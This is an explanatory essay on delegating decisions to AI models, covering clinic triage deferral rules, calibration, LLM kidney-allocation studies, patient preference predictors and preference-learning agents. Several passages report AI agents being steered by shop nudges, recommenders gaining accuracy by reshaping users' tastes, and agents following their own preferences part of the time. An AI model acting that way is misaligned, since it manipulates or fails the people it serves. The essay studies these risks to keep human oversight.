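1. Run the model beside the nurses without letting it act. It records which patient it would call and with what probability, and the nurse makes her own choice before she sees either.
2. Compare the two sets of choices, separately for each nurse and each kind of patient. A senior nurse who doesn't know which choice was whose can judge the disagreements.
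3. Check the model's calibration, which is the match between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Among calls that it gave a probability of 90%, the nurses should have made nine in ten.
4. Let the model act where it is confident, starting with a few hours a week, and defer everything else.
5. Keep asking nurses about a random sample of the calls it makes alone, and take decisions back if they start to disagree with it.

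The nurse has to choose before seeing the model's pick because advice changes people's choices. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) cites preliminary evidence that ChatGPT's advice can influence people as much as a human expert's. If the nurse sees the model's pick first, she may go along with it, and the clinic would then count her agreement as evidence that the model is accurate.

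While the model runs beside the nurses, the clinic is testing only its predictions, because the nurses' decisions produce every queue the model receives. In Step 4, the model acts on its own with real patients for the first time. Each time the clinic gives the model more decisions, the queues change, so the clinic should repeat the calibration check.

The first three steps can take a long time. If the model makes no errors in $n$ independent decisions, the clinic can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about $3/n$. Sixty decisions without an error rule out a rate above 5%, and 300 rule out a rate above 1%. The clinic would need about 30,000 decisions without a fatal mistake to rule out a fatal mistake rate above one in 10,000.

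### When the model should ask

Suppose that a wrong call costs 100, interrupting a nurse to ask costs 5, and the nurse is always right. If the model's probability of being right is $p$, acting alone has an expected cost of $100(1-p)$. It should act alone only if

$$100(1-p) < 5, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.95$$

If the nurse is wrong 2% of the time, asking her costs 5 + 2 = 7 on average, and the threshold falls to 93%. In general, when a mistake costs $L$, asking costs $c$ and the person is wrong with probability $e$, the model should act alone if

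$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{L} - e$$

The confidence a model needs before it chooses without asking should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose again that the nurse is always right, and that the penalty is 5 for asking the nurse, 1,000 for wrongly making the woman with chest pain wait, and 20 for wrongly making the man with abdominal pain wait. The model should then call the man without asking only if it is more than 99.5% confident that he should go first. It can call the woman without asking if it is more than 75% confident that she should.

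The clinic also has to decide what counts as wrong. If "right" means matching the nurse's next answer, a well-calibrated model will never be 95% confident on cases where she departs from her usual answer one time in eight, as people did with the divisive kidney pairs, so it will always ask her about them. But if the nurse finds a case close because she thinks either choice would do about as much good, picking the other patient does little harm. If the clinic sets that harm at 10 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 50%, and the model can choose without asking.

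### What overconfidence costs

The rule depends on the model's confidence being accurate. In this invented example, the model has considered 1,000 calls, and the costs are again 100 for a mistake and 5 for asking a nurse who is always right:

| Stated confidence | Calls | Actually right | What the rule does | Cost the clinic expects | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 99% | Acts | 500 | 500 |
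| 97% | 300 | 90% | Acts | 900 | 3,000 |
| 80% | 200 | 78% | Asks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All calls | 1,000 | 92.1% | | 2,400 | 4,500 |

Asking about every call would have cost 5,000. The clinic expected the model to save 2,600 of that, but it saved only 500. Nearly all of the shortfall came from the middle group, where the model's confidence was seven points too high and just above the threshold. Its average confidence over all the calls was 94.6%, only 2.5 points above its accuracy, so comparing only the overall averages would have made the problem look minor.

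The clinic can correct this by replacing the stated 97% with the observed 90%. The model would then defer on those 300 calls, and the total cost would fall to 3,000. The correction holds only while the queues resemble those used to calculate it, so the model should also defer when a queue is unlike any in the record, however high its stated confidence.

Underconfidence does less damage than overconfidence. A model that asks unnecessarily loses at most 5 per call, but one that acts when it should have asked can lose up to 95 more than it would have by asking.

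### Why some human choices must continue

If a model refers only its uncertain cases to people, they won't see its confident mistakes, so step 5 needs a random sample. Suppose the model makes 1,000 confident decisions a week and a nurse independently decides 2% of those cases. If her rate of disagreement with the model rises from 1% to 5%, the clinic will see about one disagreement a week instead of one every five weeks. It could take a couple of months to be sure that the rate had changed. A 10% sample would provide as much evidence in two weeks as the 2% sample does in ten.

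There is also a formal argument for continuing to collect people's choices. In *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026), an AI agent follows the user's preferences with probability $\alpha$ and its own the rest of the time:

$$P_{\text{agent}}(x) = \alpha P_{\text{user}}(x) + (1-\alpha) P_{\text{own}}(x)$$

Both sets of preferences follow Luce's rule, under which adding an option never changes the relative odds of the others. A mixture of the two usually breaks that rule. Suppose the user's scores for options A, B and C are 8, 1 and 1, the agent's own scores are 1, 1 and 8, and $\alpha$ is 0.7. When only A and B are on offer, the agent chooses A 3.4 times as often as B. When C is also available, it chooses A 5.9 times as often as B, because when it follows its own preferences it now mostly chooses C instead of choosing equally between A and B. Someone who sees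 only the agent's choices can therefore tell that they come from two sets of preferences, and with four or more options can usually identify both sets.

But the agent's choices don't show which set belongs to the user. If an agent follows one set 70% of the time and the other 30%, its choices look the same whichever set is hers. Only choices that the user made herself can show which it is. The test for a second set of preferences also assumes that the user follows Luce's rule. The commuter with the red and blue buses doesn't, so an agent that copied her perfectly could appear to have preferences of its own.

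### When people can't decide either

The clinic's model may give two patients equal probabilities for several reasons. If it has too little information about the case, asking a nurse helps. If half the nurses firmly favour one patient and half the other, the answer will depend on who is on duty. If every nurse is torn, asking costs 5 and the answer is close to a coin toss, so the clinic would do better to agree on a rule for these cases, such as a lottery.

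Language models seem to be poor at recognising when people are torn. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of imaginary kidney patients that people had judged in earlier studies. The Penn State-led team presented the study in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, according to a university news article (Fetzer, *Who gets the kidney?*, 2026).

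In one experiment, 289 people compared eight kinds of patient, who were young or old, light or heavy drinkers, and otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People generally put age before drinking, but they could still favour an older patient over a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Many of the models put drinking first. Two models from DeepSeek always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Most models' choices matched people's when patients differed only in age or only in drinking, so testing one feature at a time would have missed these differences.

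In another experiment, people and models could choose to flip a coin. People chose this in most scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin with a statement such as "Both patients are too similar" made little difference.

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models on answers from 132 people, using 30 answers from each person for training and 10 for testing. With the coin as a third option, the best model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%, about the same as a simple neural network trained only on these answers. The models also began to choose the coin, but over 60% of their coin flips were on pairs where the person had made a decision, and they missed more than 75% of the pairs where the person had flipped. A clinic couldn't use such a model to identify the cases that nurses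 find undecidable. The test may explain part of this failure, because the input described the patients but not the respondent, so the model couldn't tell a hesitant person from a decisive one.

People may flip a coin because the patients seem equal, because they want more information or, as Hosseini suggests in Fetzer's article, because they don't want to accept responsibility. A form that offers a coin flip should ask for the reason, because a coin flip is suitable when the patients seem equal, but a nurse who lacks information needs the patient's test results.

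### Hard and transformative choices

Villiger distinguishes easy choices from two kinds that prediction can't settle. In an easy choice, the person could in principle rank the options by the value she expects from each. A model can help her do this faster and with better information. Picking a film is easy in this sense, and so are many triage decisions.

In a hard choice, as the philosopher Ruth Chang describes it, two options are "on a par". Neither is better, but they differ too much in kind for the person to be indifferent between them. Villiger's example is someone choosing between becoming a physician to help others and becoming a philosopher to pursue truth. On Chang's account, the person can decide by committing to one career, which gives her a new reason to prefer it. A chatbot can help her think of reasons, but she has to adopt one as her own.

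If tennis and football are on a par for someone and he commits to tennis, he will choose tennis next time, just as if he had always preferred it. The record of his choices can't show the difference, so a model trained on it would treat the matter as settled and could take over a decision he needs to make himself. Villiger suggests programming systems to look for signs of parity, such as values that differ in kind and choices that fit several explanations equally well, though he only sketches how this would work.

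A transformative choice leads to an experience that the person can't evaluate until she has had it, and that may change what she values. The standard example, from the philosopher L. A. Paul, is becoming a parent. A model could predict how a woman would feel about parenthood from what similar people reported, but the prediction would rest on their values rather than hers. It could use her own data, such as how many baby videos she watches, but the general rule linking those videos to enjoying parenthood would still come from other people. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle how much weight she should give her present wishes against those she would have as a parent.

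This argument sets a high standard for a rational choice. Friends who have children can't tell her how she will value parenthood either, but most people would still want to hear from them. The argument is more convincing as a reason not to let a model make the choice than as a reason to ignore its forecast.

### A patient who can't speak

Some decisions can't wait until the person whose wishes matter is able to make them. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman with severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

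In such cases, a relative or other surrogate usually has to decide as the patient would have done, a standard called substituted judgment. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical aid in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Their patient preference predictor would use large surveys to estimate what people with the patient's characteristics, such as age, sex and religion, would want. Critics objected that treatment should depend on the patient's own values, not those of her demographic group, as *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised version, the P4. They would fine-tune a language model on the patient's own emails, posts, health records and answers to earlier questions to predict which treatment she would choose, how certain she would be, and how much say she would want her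 family to have.

Surrogates often wrongly predict what patients would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies in which surrogates tried to predict patients' answers about imagined scenarios, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, and those whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Talking about treatment beforehand made no significant difference in that review, though a 1994 study listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* linked it to better predictions.

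A high accuracy score can be misleading when almost everyone makes the same choice. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 surrogates predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96% were right. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" for every patient would have been more accurate. Corrected for chance, the surrogates' agreement with the patients was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect.

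Nobody has yet tested a full P4. A prototype that uses somewhat different methods reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6%, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). The prototype's developers, who include two critics of the P4, consider this at least as good as typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy, although those estimates come from other studies with different questions.

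Whether the prototype's 70.6% accuracy is good depends on how stable the patients' wishes are. If patients repeat their own answers 80% of the time, the consistency ceiling is 89%, far above the prototype's score. If they repeat them only 60% of the time, the ceiling is 72%, and the prototype nearly reaches it. In the kidney studies, people changed their minds about close cases within two weeks, but they were judging strangers, so the finding may not apply to people's wishes about their own treatment. Serious illness may also change what someone wants. As Earp and colleagues point out, a patient who recovers can't confirm what she would have said before she fell ill. They suggest testing predictors on people who are likely to lose capacity soon, by comparing the predictions with wishes recorded shortly before that happens.

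### Why a correct prediction isn't consent

The deferral rule has a troubling result for S. If the model can ask only a surrogate, who is wrong 32% of the time, the confidence it needs to act alone falls from 95% to 63%. A model that was 70% confident could then decide whether S lives without consulting her husband or parents.

The rule gives this answer because it counts only mistakes and interruptions. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a question of fact (what the patient would have decided) and a moral claim (that others ought to follow that decision). A predictor can answer only the question of fact. When a patient consents, she gives a particular person permission to act, and she can ask questions first, refuse, or change her mind. She may also care who decides. S might have wanted her husband to choose even if he was likely to get it wrong. The P4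 is meant to predict such wishes too, but she hadn't approved that prediction either.

A surrogate's guess isn't the patient's consent either, so this objection alone doesn't make the husband's guess better than the model's. The objection is much stronger when the patient can speak. Villiger cites another philosopher, Schwan, who suggests that a P4 might help to justify overruling a competent patient whose decision conflicts with her deeper commitments. However accurate the model is, her doctors could tell her its prediction and let her respond.

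A P4 may therefore be most useful while a person can still make her own choices. Earp and colleagues describe a proposal by Ballantyne and Style to use it to draft her advance instructions, which she could then correct and approve. The final document would contain her decisions, even though a model wrote the first draft.

Surrogates seem willing to let a predictor help them but not replace them. Of 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported using such predictors, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made.

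### Agents that choose for one user

Mistakes do much less harm when an agent picks a film or a pair of shoes, and the user can usually return the shoes. But the agent has to learn one person's preferences, often from few choices.

Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, tested this with simulated investors whose preferences they had set themselves. Each investor split a budget between two assets, only one of which would pay out, with equal probability. The investors differed in how much they disliked risk and in how much extra weight they gave to the worse result:

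$$U = \frac{1}{2+\beta}\,u(\text{better result}) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{2+\beta}\right)u(\text{worse result})$$

An investor with $\beta = 0$ weights both results equally, while one with $\beta = 0.5$ gives the better result 40% of the weight and the worse one 60%, and so pays more to avoid disappointment. Kim and colleagues showed language models between 0 and 125 of an investor's past choices and asked for recommendations on 25 new budgets.

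Recommendations generally improved with more past choices, but not for every investor. GPT-5 learned dislike of risk better than dislike of disappointment. Gemini did best with investors who strongly disliked disappointment, and Claude learned the widest range of preferences. Without any past choices, GPT-5 recommended whatever had the highest expected return. Language models also tend to predict that people will choose between gambles this way. The simulated investors never made mistakes or changed their minds, so real users would probably be harder to learn from.

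Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025) set an easier task in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, because the prompt described how much risk each of three invented insurance buyers would accept. GPT-4 and GPT-5 matched the buyers about as well as an older kind of system that looks up similar past cases, though the older system did slightly better for the buyer who would accept moderate risk.

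An agent that has learned its user's preferences may still fail to act on them. MIT Media Lab researchers ran more than 80,000 experiments with 17 shopping agents and found that product order, ratings, prices and small nudges largely determined what the agents chose. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026), a related study, found that agents respond to nudges much more strongly than people do, according to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*. A shop that learned which nudges work could steer many customers' agents at once. Developers should therefore test an agent on the same products in a different order, just as they would test a person's preferences by switching which side of the screen each option appears on.

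### Do agents narrow people's choices?

In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) studied how the variety of people's choices changes when an agent chooses for them. Their first study used 110,000 choices by 1,000 American Facebook users, each of whom followed at least 110 pages. They put 100 of each user's pages into 50 pairs and asked GPT-4o to pick one page from each pair. They gave a generic agent no information about the user, and gave a personal agent the user's age, gender, ten other pages the user followed and a summary of the user's posts.

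Compared with a random pick from each pair, both agents favoured popular pages and covered a narrower range of topics. The personal agent favoured popular pages less than the other agent did but narrowed the topics more. All these differences were small, at most about a third of a standard deviation. The comparison with a random pick is a weak test, because users who had to choose one page from each pair would have had favourites too, and might have narrowed their own range.

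The second study made a better comparison. Its 348 participants each chose 10 to 15 items from a catalogue of 150 films, books or podcasts, and agents running on GPT-5-mini chose the same number for them. The personal agent worked from a summary of the participant's past messages to ChatGPT. The table gives the differences from the participants' own choices in standard deviations:

| | Generic agent | Personal agent |
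|---|---|---|
| How unusual the items were | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Spread across categories | +0.29 | No clear difference |
| How much the items differed from each other | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agent chose much more popular items than people did, but its choices were more varied. The personal agent chose less popular items that were slightly more alike. The agents therefore narrowed choices in only some respects. The personal agents' choices became more alike when they chose one item at a time, or worked from the participant's earlier choices of the same kind instead of the summary. These measures don't show whether people would have enjoyed the agents' choices.

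An agent that always picks the most likely option can cause this kind of narrowing. For example, someone who watches comedies 70% of the time and documentaries 30% of the time will get only comedies.

### Records that contain the model's own choices

Suppose this viewer's record contains 100 films she chose herself, 70 of them comedies. The agent then picks 100 comedies for her, and the service adds them to the record, which is now 85% comedies. Once the agent has picked slightly more than 500, the share passes 95%. An agent retrained on this record would be confident enough under the deferral rule to stop asking her, although she hasn't made any choices since the agent took over.

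Her tastes may also change. People often come to like what they see repeatedly. Villiger, following the philosopher Nate Sharadin, points out that a recommender can become more accurate by changing people's preferences to fit its predictions. If the viewer comes to like comedies more because they are all she sees, the agent's score on a prediction test will rise. The developer can't tell from the score whether the agent has learned her taste or changed it.

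Choosing can change a preference. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected option less, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. An agent that makes close choices for people may therefore influence their preferences most when those preferences are least settled, which is also when records of their choices show least about what they want.

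Something similar could happen at the clinic. Nurses hired after the hand-over will see mostly queues that the model has managed, and may learn to choose as it does. If they agree with it when the clinic samples their choices, the clinic can't be sure from their agreement that the model is still right.

A simple precaution is to record whether a person or the model made each choice, and whether the person had seen the model's suggestion. Developers can then retrain only on choices that people made unaided. This keeps the model's picks out of the training data, but those picks can still affect the data by influencing people's later choices.

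To measure that effect, a developer needs people who haven't used the system. A film service could switch the agent off for a random group of users and compare their later choices with everyone else's. A clinic could let nurses keep choosing at one site or on some shifts, which would also give them practice for when the model fails.

A difference between the groups would show that the system had changed people, but not whether the change was bad. A viewer might be glad that an agent introduced her to documentaries. Kanwal and Tran want systems to allow only changes that people endorse on reflection, but someone whose tastes have changed will judge the change by her new tastes. A developer could ask her before the agent starts which changes she would welcome, and ask again a year later. But if her answers differ, someone has to decide which to follow.
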